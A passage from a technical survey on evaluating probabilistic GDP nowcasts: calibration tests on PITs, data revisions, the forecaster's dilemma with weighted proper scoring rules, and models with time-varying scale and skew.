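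### Tests that use every PIT

Whether PITs should be independent depends on when the nowcast comes out. By the time of the last nowcast for a quarter, the official figure for the previous quarter has been out for about three months, so the forecaster knows the last error and should not repeat it. Early in the quarter that figure is still missing, so an unexpected slump can cause large errors in two nowcasts in a row even if both densities were the best possible. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, note that the PITs of ideal forecasts made k periods ahead can be dependent up to k − 1 periods apart.

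Weekly updates create a stronger dependence, because a dozen nowcasts of one quarter share a single outcome. The more than 500 nowcasts pooled from 44 quarters are therefore not independent observations. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) offers a calibration test for such sequences. It derives synthetic PITs from the successive forecasts of one event, and these are independent if the forecasts are calibrated.

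For ordinary PITs, Diebold and colleagues recommended graphs over formal tests, because a rejection alone does not show what is wrong with the densities. They paired the histogram with correlograms, which plot the correlation between values one, two or more periods apart. A correlogram of the PITs shows whether misses in one direction tend to follow each other. A correlogram of their squared deviations from the average shows whether large misses cluster, which suggests that the scale of the densities fails to adjust. The method takes the densities as given, so it does not account for error in estimating their parameters.

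Jeremy Berkowitz's test of 2001 turns each PIT into z = Φ⁻¹(u), which is standard normal if the density is right. For a normal density, z is simply the miss in standard deviations. The evaluator fits

zₜ = μ + ρzₜ₋₁ + εₜ

and uses a likelihood ratio to test jointly that z has mean zero, variance one and no correlation with its previous value. When the estimate of ρ is zero, the statistic reduces to n(s² + μ̂² − 1 − ln s²), where s² is the sample variance of z, and the 5% critical value is 7.81. With n = 44 and no bias, the test rejects only if s falls outside the range from 0.72 to 1.31. With the right variance, the average of z has to be more than 0.42 from zero.

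Berkowitz's test uses only the mean, variance and first-order correlation of z, so it can miss a wrong skew. It is also sensitive to a single extreme outcome. If 43 quarters fit perfectly and one outcome is eight standard deviations away, the statistic rises to about 24 and the test rejects decisively. Many researchers drop the condition on ρ when they expect dependence. Knüppel (2011), in *Evaluating the calibration of multi-step-ahead density forecasts using raw moments*, points out that this variant still assumes that the equation above describes the dependence correctly. If it doesn't, the test rejects correct densities at the wrong rate even in very large samples.

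Knüppel's test rescales the PITs to y = √12(u − ½). Under calibration, the averages of y, y², y³ and y⁴ should be near 0, 1, 0 and 1.8. The test weights the gaps between the actual and expected averages using an estimate of their covariance that allows for correlation over time. The first average responds to location, the second to scale, and the third helps detect wrong skew. In simulations with 200 observations, the same four-average test applied to z rejected correct densities 13% to 35% of the time, against a nominal 5%. When Knüppel's preferred version was applied to y, the rejection rate never rose much above 7%.

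All the methods performed poorly in small samples with strong dependence. With 50 observations and a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring outcomes, even the best test detected a mean that was wrong by half a standard deviation only 11% of the time. Late nowcasts should have much less dependence. Knüppel also does not account for estimated parameters.

Even when a model is correct, having to estimate its parameters adds to the forecast error. If growth is normal and the forecaster estimates its mean from 20 quarters, the error variance is 5% larger than the variance of growth. A density that ignores this is slightly too narrow. Some tests correct for estimation error so that they evaluate the model at its ideal parameter values. In *Alternative Tests for Correct Specification of Conditional Predictive Densities*, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2016) instead test the density as the forecaster issued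 it, including estimation error. This suits users of nowcasts, and it works for surveys whose methods outsiders cannot see. They applied their tests to the Survey of Professional Forecasters and to a standard macroeconomic model, and found the densities generally misspecified.

Their first statistic is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap, over all r from 0 to 1, between r and the share of PITs at or below r. Their second, the Cramér–von Mises statistic, adds up the squared gaps. Neither requires grouping the PITs into bins. The theory requires parameters estimated on a window of fixed length, so it excludes models re-estimated on an expanding window. When PITs are dependent, the evaluator has to simulate new critical values from the estimated correlations.

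With 44 independent quarters, the textbook 5% critical value for the largest gap is 1.36/√44, or about 0.20. A nowcasting model whose scale is a third too small would produce a gap of only 0.10 in an infinite sample, so it would usually pass. A model can therefore pass the test over eleven years and still have badly wrong probabilities.

### Right on average and wrong in recessions

A histogram can also be flat when a model's faults cancel out across quarters. Suppose a model's errors in quarterly growth average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points in expansions and 1.2 in recessions, and recessions make up 10% of quarters. A forecaster mixes the two error distributions in those proportions and puts the same mixture around every point nowcast. Over the long run the PITs are exactly uniform. The 95% interval is always the point nowcast plus or minus 1.01 percentage points,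 and it covers 95% of all outcomes, but 98.9% of those in expansions and 60% of those in recessions.

This forecaster is calibrated on average but not conditionally on the state of the economy. Conditional calibration requires the stated probabilities to match the observed frequencies within every group of quarters that the forecaster could have identified on the day of the nowcast, such as those in which employment had already fallen for two months. Correcting average miscalibration cannot ensure this. Wu and Griffin make this point about methods that reshape every density by one fixed rule, and they let the rule change over time instead.

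Gneiting and colleagues showed that forecasters who don't use the right density can still produce a nearly flat histogram. In each of 10,000 rounds, they drew a number μ from a standard normal distribution and then an outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. The ideal forecaster knew μ and used the right density. Another forecaster ignored μ and always issued the long-run distribution, a normal with mean 0 and variance 2. A third, adapted from an example by Hamill, chose at random among densities that were centred too high, centred too low or too wide. All three had nearly flat histograms, and their 90% intervals covered 90.0%, 90.7% and 89.5% of outcomes.

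A stricter standard, auto-calibration, requires that outcomes follow the stated density across all the occasions on which the forecaster issued it. *Score-based calibration testing for multivariate forecast distributions* (2022) describes uniform PITs as only one consequence of auto-calibration. But the forecaster who ignores μ also meets this standard, because that forecaster issues the same density every round and the outcomes over all rounds follow it.

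Mitchell and Wallis (2011), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts: Forecast Combinations, Model Mixtures, Calibration and Sharpness*, objected that the example is unrealistic for economic time series. In the example, the numbers μ are independent from one round to the next, so a forecaster who ignores them makes errors with no pattern over time. Economic conditions persist, so a forecaster who ignored them would make runs of similar errors that a test of independence could find. The objection is strong for long samples, because the fixed-width forecaster above would have clusters of large misses in recessions, and a correlogram of squared deviations would eventually show them. But a recession of two or three quarters contributes only one or two pairs of neighbouring misses, so eleven years of data may contain little evidence of the problem.

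A more direct check relates the PITs to information available on the day of the nowcast. For instance, an evaluator can regress z² on an indicator of weak employment to see whether large errors were predictable. The information can also come from competing forecasts. *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2015) develops tests of whether a forecaster's densities are right given the information in a set of competing densities, including when outcomes depend on each other. If a competing density's scale rises before large errors, a fixed-width density fails this test in principle, even if its own PIT histogram is flat.

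### Why calibration is not enough

The long-run distribution of growth, the earlier example of a forecast without miscalibration, is nearly useless for judging the current quarter. It would have given the same probability of contraction in the autumn of 2008 as in any boom. It lacks sharpness, which is the concentration of the density. In the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, the ideal forecaster's 90% intervals were 3.29 units wide, while the forecaster who ignored μ had intervals 4.65 units wide with almost the same coverage. The CRPS, which rewards both calibration and sharpness (lower is better), was 0.56 for the ideal forecaster and 0.78 for the one who ignored μ.

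Sharpness depends only on the forecast, so anyone can increase it by publishing narrower densities. Gneiting and colleagues therefore propose making densities as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated. Average width is too crude a measure for nowcasts, because a good model may need wide densities in some quarters and narrow ones in others. *Calibration and Resolution Diagnostics for Bank of England Density Forecasts* measures both calibration and discrimination, which it calls resolution, for the Bank of England's stated probability that annual output growth would exceed 2.5%.

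### Which GDP figure is the outcome?

Every PIT depends on which GDP figure the evaluator uses as the outcome. BEA's advance estimate for 2008:Q4, published on 30 January 2009, was an annualised −3.8%. BEA revised it to −6.2% four weeks later and to −6.3% in the third estimate. It attributed most of the February revision to inventories, exports and consumer spending on nondurable goods. BEA explains that some of the data behind an advance estimate cover only two months of the quarter, so it has to make assumptions about the third month.

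For the normal density centred on −2.6% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, the PIT is 0.14 with the advance estimate of GDP growth and 0.0005 with the second. Within a month, the data revision alone makes an ordinary miss look like a failure of the nowcast.

*Revisions to Gross Domestic Product, Gross Domestic Income, and Their Major Components* (Fixler, de Francisco and Schaaf, 2024) reports that revisions to annualised real growth from the advance to the latest estimate averaged zero over 1999–2022, with a standard deviation of 1.56 percentage points. This is larger than the typical last-day nowcast error of 1.1 points against the advance estimate before 2020, although the two samples cover different years. If errors and revisions are independent and normal, their sum has a standard deviation of 1.9 points, and a 95% interval that is correct for the advance estimate would cover the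 latest estimate only 74% of the time.

The advance estimate is the natural choice for scoring forecasts of the first release. It is published soon after the quarter ends and is at the same stage of revision for every quarter. The latest estimate uses more complete data, but it also reflects changes in definitions that forecasters could not have known about, and older quarters have been revised more times than recent ones. The third estimate uses more complete data than the advance estimate and comes before most of those later revisions. Whichever estimate the evaluator chooses should be the one the forecaster was trying to predict, and both models in a comparison must be scored against it.

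A density for a later figure has to include the uncertainty about revisions. Kuang (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty with Revised Economic Data*, writes the later figure as

B = m + E + D,

where m is the point nowcast, E its error against the first release and D the revision. For each possible error e, the method forms the first release m + e, predicts how BEA would revise a figure of that size, and adds the two. Weighting the results by the probability of each e gives the full density of B. Records of revisions can help even for periods in which nobody saved a nowcast, so the forecaster often has many more revisions than errors to learn from.

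Adding the two variances is safe only if errors and revisions are uncorrelated. In one of Kuang's examples, both have a variance of 1, and raising their correlation from −0.1 to 0.8 doubles the variance of their sum, from 1.8 to 3.6. In 2008:Q4 the error and the revision were in the same direction, with growth 1.2 points below the nowcast and the first revision lowering it by another 2.4 points.

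A constant revision variance would also have failed in that quarter. The February revision was four times the standard deviation of revisions from the advance to the second estimate, which was 0.59 points over 1999–2022. Including this variance in the density raises the PIT of −6.2% only from 0.0005 to 0.002. Fixler and colleagues find that revisions seldom change the broad picture, but they list the early quarters of the Great Recession and the pandemic among the exceptions. A density for revised growth therefore needs a scale that can widen in recessions to reflect uncertainty in the official data as well as in the model.

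Kuang tested the method on US inflation, where using all the revision records improved the intervals for all four price series. For GDP, the main risk is that old revisions are a poor guide to new ones. In Kuang's simulations, when the revisions followed an unchanged pattern, adding 200 older records lowered a score that penalises wide intervals and outcomes that fall outside them from 4.01 to 3.86. When the older revisions had been one percentage point higher on average, the score rose to 5.02. Fixler and colleagues report that faster delivery of Census Bureau data since 2015 has already changed how BEA revises its early GDP estimates.

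## Can forecasters be judged on recessions alone?

People who use density nowcasts care most about recessions, but scoring the models only on recession quarters can give misleading results, even with a proper scoring rule. When the evaluator picks quarters by their outcome, a forecaster who always predicts a recession is never penalized for false alarms.

Suppose quarterly growth is normal with mean 0.6% and standard deviation 0.6 percentage points, so it falls below zero in 16% of quarters. An honest forecaster publishes this density. A gloomy forecaster always publishes a normal density with the same standard deviation but a mean of −0.3%, which implies a 69% chance of contraction. The table shows their average scores.

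| Forecaster | Log score, all quarters | Log score, contractions only | CRPS, all quarters | CRPS, contractions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | −0.91 | −1.67 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Gloomy | −2.03 | −0.51 | 0.69 | 0.18 |

The honest forecaster scores much better than the gloomy one over all quarters under both rules (higher is better for the log score, lower for the CRPS). But the gloomy forecaster scores much better when only contractions are counted, despite not knowing when they will come.

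Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2017), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, named the problem and demonstrated it by simulation. They drew a number μ from a normal distribution with variance 1/3, then an outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 2/3. The perfect forecaster knew μ and published the correct density, while an "extremist" published the same density shifted up by 2.5. Over 10,000 rounds, the perfect forecaster had an average CRPS of 0.46 and the extremist 2.05. Among the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the better average, 0.79 against 0.96. The reversal disappeared when μ accounted for most of the variation in the outcome, because the perfect forecaster could then anticipate the extremes. The distortion should therefore be worse for nowcasts made early in a quarter than on its last day.

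Some evidence suggests the same pattern among real forecasters. Lerch and colleagues cite work by Denrell and Fang on the Wall Street Journal's survey of economists, which found that economists who were more accurate on extreme outcomes tended to be less accurate overall.

### The dilemma in US GDP growth

Lerch and colleagues also compared four models of quarterly US GDP growth from 1985:Q1 to 2011:Q2. The simplest predicts growth from its values in the two previous quarters, with a constant shock variance. Another lets the coefficients and the variance drift over time. The other two are versions of these models that also include inflation, unemployment and a short-term interest rate. For each quarter, the models used the data published at the time, which ended with the previous quarter. The outcome was the second available estimate of growth. The table gives the results for the current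 quarter, first for all 106 quarters and then for the roughly 10% in which quarterly growth was below 0.1%. The log scores have the opposite sign from those in the paper, so higher is better.

| Model | CRPS, all quarters | CRPS, growth below 0.1% | Log score, all quarters | Log score, growth below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth only, constant | 0.330 | 0.654 | −1.04 | −1.63 |
| Growth only, drifting | 0.292 | 0.659 | −0.83 | −2.02 |
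| Four variables, constant | 0.385 | 0.827 | −1.12 | −2.07 |
| Four variables, drifting | 0.359 | 0.798 | −1.00 | −2.03 |

The drifting growth-only model has the best average score over all quarters but loses its lead in the weak ones. The reversal is large under the log score but tiny under the CRPS, where it could easily be chance with about eleven quarters. A likely reason for the reversal is that the constant models generally had wider densities, which worsened their scores in calm quarters, and scoring only the weak quarters leaves the calm ones out.

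When the evaluation was limited to the quarters with the highest inflation, all four models appeared to predict inflation better four quarters ahead than in the current quarter. For the simplest model, the CRPS was 0.157 four quarters ahead and 0.214 in the current quarter. More information is unlikely to have made the forecasts worse, so the difference more plausibly comes from selecting only high-inflation quarters.

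### Why multiplying the log score by a weight fails

A tempting compromise is to keep every quarter but multiply its score by a weight w(y) that is larger when the outcome y is low. Dropping the other quarters is the extreme case, with a weight of 1 below zero and 0 above. Suppose the forecaster believes the density g and publishes f. The expected weighted log score is

∫ w(y) g(y) log f(y) dy = c ∫ h(y) log f(y) dy,

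where c = ∫ w(y) g(y) dy and h(y) = w(y)g(y)/c. The function h is itself a density, and the expected log score under h is highest when f = h. The forecaster therefore does best by publishing the belief multiplied by the weight and rescaled, which differs from the belief unless the weight is constant.

If a score counts only the quarters in which GDP contracts, a forecaster does best by declaring a contraction certain every quarter. If contractions instead count double, a forecaster who believes the chance of one is 16% gets the best expected score by stating 27%. Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk (2011), in *Likelihood-based scoring rules for comparing density forecasts in tails*, point out that tests based on such weighted scores are biased towards densities with more probability in the chosen region, whether or not the extra probability is warranted. The same problem arises when the CRPS or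 any other proper scoring rule is multiplied by a weight that depends on the outcome.

### Three weighted scores that stay proper

The threshold-weighted CRPS attaches the weight to the thresholds at which the rule checks the forecast, instead of to the outcome:

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(x) (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx.

The squared gap at each threshold is a Brier score, and a sum of proper scores with weights fixed in advance is also proper. With w(x) = 1 below zero and 0 above, a quarter of positive growth still counts, because the forecaster receives a penalty for a false alarm equal to ∫ F(x)² dx over all x below zero.

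For simulated draws, Allen describes computing this version by replacing every positive draw with zero, doing the same to the outcome, and taking the ordinary CRPS. The earlier example had draws of −0.4, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.2 and an outcome of −0.2. The draws become −0.4, 0, 0 and 0, and the outcome stays at −0.2. The average distance to the outcome is 0.2 and half the average distance between draws is 0.075, so the score is 0.125, compared with 0.375 without the weight.

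The quantile-weighted CRPS puts the weight on probability levels. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, propose it alongside the threshold version. If QS is the quantile score at level τ, it is

qwCRPS(F, y) = 2 ∫ v(τ) QS(F⁻¹(τ), y) dτ, with τ running from 0 to 1.

A common weight for the left tail is v(τ) = (1 − τ)². It emphasizes the lower quantiles of every density, including those in booms, so it suits evaluators interested in growth-at-risk. It cannot single out growth below zero, because zero is at a different quantile each quarter.

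The censored log score, which Diks and colleagues introduced, repairs the log score by adding a term for the outcomes outside the region:

CSL(F, y) = w(y) log f(y) + (1 − w(y)) log(1 − ∫ w(x) f(x) dx).

With the weight on growth below zero, a contraction earns the usual log f(y), and any other quarter earns the logarithm of the probability that growth would not be negative. In effect, the rule treats all non-negative outcomes as one event. The expected loss from publishing F when the forecaster believes G is

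∫ g(x) log[g(x)/f(x)] dx + (1 − G(0)) log[(1 − G(0))/(1 − F(0))],

with the integral taken over x below zero. This is a Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two censored distributions, so it is never negative. *Localizing strictly proper scoring rules* extends the idea to other rules: the paper censors the distribution outside the region of interest and then applies any strictly proper score.

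The next table shows the honest and gloomy forecasters' scores under all three rules. The threshold-weighted CRPS and the censored log score put their weight on growth below zero, and the quantile-weighted CRPS weights quantile level τ by (1 − τ)².

| Rule | Honest, growth −0.3% | Gloomy, growth −0.3% | Honest, growth 0.6% | Gloomy, growth 0.6% | Honest, long-run average | Gloomy, long-run average |
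|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold-weighted CRPS (lower is better) | 0.240 | 0.120 | 0.004 | 0.178 | 0.046 | 0.176 |
| Quantile-weighted CRPS (lower is better) | 0.175 | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.180 | 0.103 | 0.185 |
| Censored log score (higher is better) | −1.53 | −0.41 | −0.17 | −1.18 | −0.41 | −1.07 |

The gloomy forecaster still scores better in the contraction. But the average now also includes about five ordinary quarters for each contraction, so the honest forecaster scores better overall under every rule.

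In the GDP application, the drifting growth-only model regained its lead under the threshold-weighted CRPS. It scored 0.052, against 0.062 for the constant version, with the weight on quarterly growth below 0.1%. Lerch and colleagues did not use the censored log score there because they had computed their log scores from a fitted normal curve, which makes the censored score improper. Allen likewise recommends weighted versions of the CRPS when a forecast consists only of draws, because kernel estimates of the density are least reliable in the tails.

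### What weighting cannot do

Weighted scores can focus an evaluation on recessions, but they add no data. If one of two competing densities is true, the Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that the most powerful test between them uses the ratio of their full densities, whose logarithm is the difference in unweighted log scores. In simulations by Lerch and colleagues, weighted scores were not consistently better than unweighted ones at detecting the better forecast, and in the GDP application, weighted scores generally gave larger p-values.

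Extreme thresholds can also mislead. Suppose an evaluator puts all the weight on quarterly growth below −3%, and no quarter in the sample was that bad. Every quarter's score then depends only on how much probability the model gave to growth below −3%, and the model that gave it the least probability scores best. Using samples of 100 draws from a heavy-tailed distribution, Lerch and colleagues found that tests with the threshold-weighted CRPS and the censored log score increasingly favoured a forecast whose tail was too thin as the threshold became more extreme. A growth threshold near zero is safer because the sample will contain at least some quarters on each side.

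### Caring more about one side

Weighting a region is different from weighting the direction of an error. A finance ministry may think it worse to understate the risk of a slump than to overstate it by the same amount. Iacopini, Ravazzolo and Rossini (2022), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Evaluating Density Forecasts with Asymmetric Loss Functions*, build a score for such users, which they call the asymmetric continuous probability score, or ACPS. Higher is better, and a parameter c between 0 and 1 sets the asymmetry:

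ACPS(F, y; c) = ∫ k(x) [c² − F(x)²] dx over x below y, plus ∫ k(x) [(1 − c)² − (1 − F(x))²] dx over x above y,

where k(x) is 1/c² if F(x) ≤ c and 1/(1 − c)² if F(x) > c. Far out in both tails the expression inside the integrals tends to 1, so in practice the evaluator has to integrate over a finite range and use the same range for every forecast.

Suppose the true chance of a contraction, meaning growth below a threshold of zero, is 16%. One forecaster states 4% and another 28%. Both are off by 12 percentage points, so the Brier score penalizes them equally. With c = 0.1, the expected score at this threshold is [(c − 0.16)² − (p − 0.16)²]/T for a stated probability p, where T is c² = 0.01 when p is at most c and (1 − c)² = 0.81 otherwise. The 28% forecast scores −0.013 and the 4% forecast scores −1.08. Stating 16% scores 0.004, the highest possible, so the rule remains proper. A value of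 c below 0.5 penalizes excessive optimism about growth more heavily, a value above 0.5 penalizes excessive pessimism more heavily, and 0.5 gives the same ranking as the CRPS.

An asymmetric loss describes what the user fears, whereas a skewed density describes how growth is distributed. A forecaster who believes growth is symmetric should publish a symmetric density under the ACPS whatever the value of c, so a good score at c = 0.05 is no evidence that negative skew helped. In one simulation by Iacopini and colleagues, the true distribution was normal with mean 2, and none of the four candidates matched it. A different normal density, with no skew, was best at each value of c: one centred on 0 at c = 0.05, one centred on 3 at c = 0.5, and a very wide one centred on 0 at c = 0.95.

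A user's loss function can legitimately shift a point nowcast. If a user considers each point of overprediction three times as bad as a point of underprediction, the best single number is the 25th percentile of the density. For the honest forecaster's density that is 0.2% instead of 0.6%, and the forecast errors will average +0.4 percentage points. This bias comes entirely from the user's preferences. Conversely, Iacopini and colleagues cite research that interprets a tendency to overpredict GDP growth as a sign that policymakers fear underprediction more. A run of errors on one side can therefore reflect preferences, a wrong location or missing skew, and the errors alone are not enough to tell which.

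Choosing c is awkward because users seldom state how lopsided their losses are. Iacopini and colleagues report results for several values of c. For one-month-ahead forecasts of US employment growth, the best of 13 models was different at c = 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95.

### Selecting quarters by what was known

An evaluator can study bad times with an ordinary score by selecting quarters using information available on the day of the nowcast, as when checking conditional calibration. For example, the evaluator might keep only the quarters in which credit spreads, the extra interest that risky borrowers pay, were above a level fixed in advance. If x is that information, the weight w(x) on each quarter is already known when the forecaster publishes, so the honest density still maximises the expected weighted score. In the simulation, selecting rounds by μ cannot reverse the ranking of the extremist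 and the perfect forecaster in expectation, because the extremist's expected log score is 4.7 lower at every value of μ.

Evaluators can also select quarters by the forecast density itself, as the auto-calibration standard does. Lerch and colleagues explain that this is sound for checking calibration. An outside indicator is better for ranking two models, because if a model were scored only on quarters when it predicted a contraction, its owner could avoid difficult quarters by never predicting one.

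Official recession dates do not qualify as prior information because, in the United States, a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) sets them afterwards, often long afterwards. It announced in December 2008 that a recession had begun in December 2007, and in September 2010 that the recession had ended in June 2009. A forecaster nowcasting 2008:Q1 therefore could not have looked up whether the economy was officially in recession. The committee also considers GDP, among other series, so selecting quarters by recession date partly selects on the outcome. The resulting distortion is milder than when the evaluator selects directly on negative growth, because the two do not fully overlap. For example, the advance estimate for 2022:Q1 showed a contraction, but that quarter was not part of a recession.

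Many studies nonetheless report separate scores for recessions and expansions. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) argues that even simply splitting forecasts by their outcome biases the evaluation. For example, the honest forecaster has the best average log score overall but loses to a different rival in each group. In contractions, the gloomy forecaster's average is 1.16 better than the honest forecaster's. In all other quarters, a cheerful forecaster who always centres the density on 0.77% instead of 0.6% beats the honest forecaster by 0.04.

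Such a table is useful for showing where a model outperforms, provided that it includes both columns and the total. The gloomy forecaster gains 1.16 in each contraction and loses 1.56 in each other quarter, and weighting these figures by 16% and 84% gives the overall deficit of 1.13. The recession column alone cannot show which model to trust when it is unclear whether a recession is starting.

The same selection affects forecast errors. The honest forecaster's point nowcast of 0.6% is right on average, but every contraction produces a negative error, averaging −0.9 percentage points. A density with permanent negative skew would appear to have predicted the direction of the error correctly in each of those quarters.

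## How do models let scale and skew change from quarter to quarter?

A density's scale and skew are informative about a particular quarter only if they respond to data. Some models use outside indicators, such as credit spreads, and others use the size and sign of their own recent errors. Quantile regressions rely on indicators, stochastic volatility models rely mainly on errors, and score-driven models can use both.

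### Quantile regression and a fitted skewed t

The best-known method fits a separate regression for each quantile of growth. *Vulnerable Growth* (Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone, 2016) applied it to US data starting in 1973, with the latest quarter's GDP growth and the National Financial Conditions Index (NFCI) as predictors. The NFCI is a weighted average of 105 measures of financial activity and is positive when conditions are tighter than average. The paper forecasts growth one and four quarters ahead, so its densities aren't nowcasts, but much of the later work on skew builds on its method.

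At quantile level τ the forecast is

Q(τ) = x′β(τ),

where x holds a constant and the predictors, and β(τ) holds the coefficients with the lowest total quantile score over the sample. The coefficients on the NFCI turned out to differ greatly between low and high quantiles, while those on current GDP growth were about the same at every level. Financial conditions therefore change the width of the density, and current growth mostly shifts it sideways.

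A handful of quantiles is not yet a density, so in a second step Adrian and colleagues fit a curve called the skewed t. With z = (y − μ)/σ, its density is

f(y) = (2/σ) t(z; ν) T(αz√((ν + 1)/(ν + z²)); ν + 1).

Here t and T are the density and distribution function of Student's t, a bell curve with fatter tails than the normal. The parameters μ and σ set the location and scale, ν sets the thickness of the tails, and α sets the skew, which is negative when α is negative. Each quarter's parameters are the four values that bring the curve's 5th, 25th, 75th and 95th percentiles as close as possible to the estimated ones.

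The main finding was that the lower quantiles of growth vary widely over time while the upper ones hardly change. This pattern can occur without any change in skew. Suppose that under average financial conditions the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of annualised growth are −1.0%, 2.5% and 6.0%, and that a one-unit rise in the NFCI lowers them by 3.0, 1.5 and 0 points. After the rise they are −4.0%, 1.0% and 6.0%, and the median is still halfway between the other two. A normal distribution would produce the same changes if its mean fell from 2.5% to 1.0% and its standard deviation rose from 2.1 to 3.0 points. With the same shifts in the 5th and 95th percentiles, the density would become negatively skewed only if the median fell by less than 1.5 points.

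The evidence in *Vulnerable Growth* itself points both ways. Adrian and colleagues describe the densities in recessions as left-skewed, and with data for 2008:Q4, adding the NFCI made the skew more negative. But they also report that α and ν were fairly stable over time, that σ closely followed the NFCI, and that changes in location and scale did most of the work. As a check, they estimated a model with normal shocks:

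yₜ₊₁ = γ₀ + γ₁xₜ + σₜεₜ₊₁, with ln σₜ² = δ₀ + δ₁xₜ.

It reproduced the stable upper tail and the volatile lower tail, although its density is symmetric in every quarter.

Another approach is to model the parameters of the skewed t directly, without using quantiles. In *Supplement*, Plagborg-Møller, Reichlin and colleagues (2020) make the location, the logarithm of the scale and the shape α each a linear function of the latest growth figure and a set of predictors. A separate equation for α lets an indicator affect the skew without affecting the scale. They caution that skew depends on rare events and may be hard to estimate precisely with data that go back only to the 1970s.

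The second step of the quantile method, fitting a skewed t, can smooth away features of the estimated quantiles because a skewed t has only one peak. Mitchell, Poon and Zhu (2021), in *Constructing Density Forecasts from Quantile Regressions*, skip this step. They estimate more quantiles, for example 19 from the 5th to the 95th percentile, and spread the probability evenly between neighbours, so the density between quantiles q₁ and q₂ at levels τ₁ and τ₂ is (τ₂ − τ₁)/(q₂ − q₁). They add normal tails beyond the lowest and highest quantiles. With the same regressions that Adrian and colleagues used, this method produced densities with several peaks in recessions, and these were as accurate as the skewed t densities or slightly more accurate. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that the main change over the business cycle is the appearance of extra peaks, not asymmetry.

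Those peaks are also somewhat suspect. If two neighbouring quantiles are five percentage points of probability apart and 0.4 points of growth apart, the density between them is 0.125. If estimation error narrows the gap to 0.2 points of growth, the density doubles. There have been few recessions since 1973 from which to estimate such gaps, so a second peak may be noise. The objection still matters for anyone who measures skew from a fitted curve, because the choice of curve determines which shapes can appear.

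Quantile regression can also produce nowcasts if it uses data published during the quarter. Castelnuovo and Mori (2025), in *Uncertainty, Skewness, and the Business Cycle Through the MIDAS Lens*, use monthly data on financial conditions to predict the quantiles of quarterly GDP growth, and find that this improves on a model with only quarterly data.

### Updating each parameter by the gradient of the log density

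After every outcome, a score-driven model moves its parameters in the direction that would have made the outcome more likely. "Score" here means the gradient of the log density with respect to the parameters, evaluated at the outcome, rather than a forecast's grade. For a normal density, the gradient is (y − μ)/σ² for the location μ and z² − 1 for ln σ, where z is the error in standard deviations. A positive error raises the location. An error of more than one standard deviation in either direction raises the scale, and a smaller error lowers it.

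Delle Monache, De Polis and Petrella (2024), in *Modeling and Forecasting Macroeconomic Downside Risk*, add skew. Their version of the skewed t resembles the two-piece normal: it has scale (1 − ϱ)σ to the left of the mode and (1 + ϱ)σ to the right, so a negative ϱ means negative skew. The parameters follow

fₜ₊₁ = Asₜ + Bfₜ + CXₜ,

where f holds the location, the log scale and a transformed version of ϱ, and s holds the gradients after rescaling. The matrix A sets how fast the parameters learn from errors, B sets how long changes last, and C sets the influence of the predictors X. In the main specification, X contains the NFCI's four components, which track risk, credit, leverage and nonfinancial leverage. Each parameter also has a slow-moving part that can drift permanently, so the model can separate a recession from a lasting change in the economy.

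The table shows the gradients for a density that starts out symmetric, with a scale of 1 and the tails of a t distribution with five degrees of freedom. The model rescales these gradients and multiplies them by its learning rates.

| Error, in units of the scale | Push on location | Push on log scale | Push on shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.57 | −0.71 | −0.29 |
| −1 | −1.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
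| −2 | −1.33 | +1.67 | −2.67 |
| +2 | +1.33 | +1.67 | +2.67 |
| −6 | −0.88 | +4.27 | −5.27 |

The scale depends only on the size of the error, but the skew also depends on its sign. A slump and an equally surprising boom both widen the next density, but the slump makes its skew more negative and the boom makes it more positive. When a recession begins with a large negative error, the density therefore becomes both wider and more negatively skewed.

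The last row shows how fat tails limit the effect of outliers. An error of −6 moves the location less than an error of −2 does, because the model discounts part of the larger error as an outlier. With a normal density, the same error would push the log scale by +35 instead of +4.27. Delle Monache and colleagues credit this discounting for the model's stability in 2020.

In this model ϱ affects the mean as well as the skew. The location μ is the mode, and the mean is μ + gσϱ, where g is about 1.9 with five degrees of freedom. If σ is 2 annualised percentage points and ϱ is −0.3, the mean lies 1.1 points below the mode. In the estimates by Delle Monache and colleagues, the location barely moved over the sample, and most of the cyclical movement in the mean came from the shape. A more negative ϱ in a recession therefore partly reflects a lower mean forecast.

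### Sharing scale and skew between GDP and monthly data

GDP supplies only four errors a year, which is little to learn from. Labonne (2025), in *Asymmetric uncertainty*, brings in monthly series from FRED-MD, on the idea that their errors tend to become larger, or lopsided, at the same time as those for GDP. The model uses about thirteen series. Each series i has a skewed t density in month t, and each of its parameters combines a slow trend with a factor common to all the series:

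μᵢₜ = μ̄ᵢₜ + Λᵢμ̃ₜ for the location,

σᵢₜ = exp(σ̄ᵢₜ + Λ′ᵢσ̃ₜ) for the scale,

αᵢₜ = tanh(ᾱᵢₜ + Λ″ᵢα̃ₜ) for the shape.

Bars mark the trends and tildes mark the common factors. The tanh function keeps the shape between −1 and 1. As in the dynamic factor model, the loadings Λ tie each series to the factors. To update a common factor, the model adds up the gradients from only the series that have a figure for the month, which lets it handle the ragged edge. If employment, production and stock prices all differ from their forecasts by more than usual, the common scale factor rises. If most series come in below their forecasts, the common shape factor moves towards negative skew.

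Because the loadings differ, a series can matter for the scale but not the location. Labonne notes, for example, that the stock market is only weakly related to the level of activity but is a good indicator of uncertainty.

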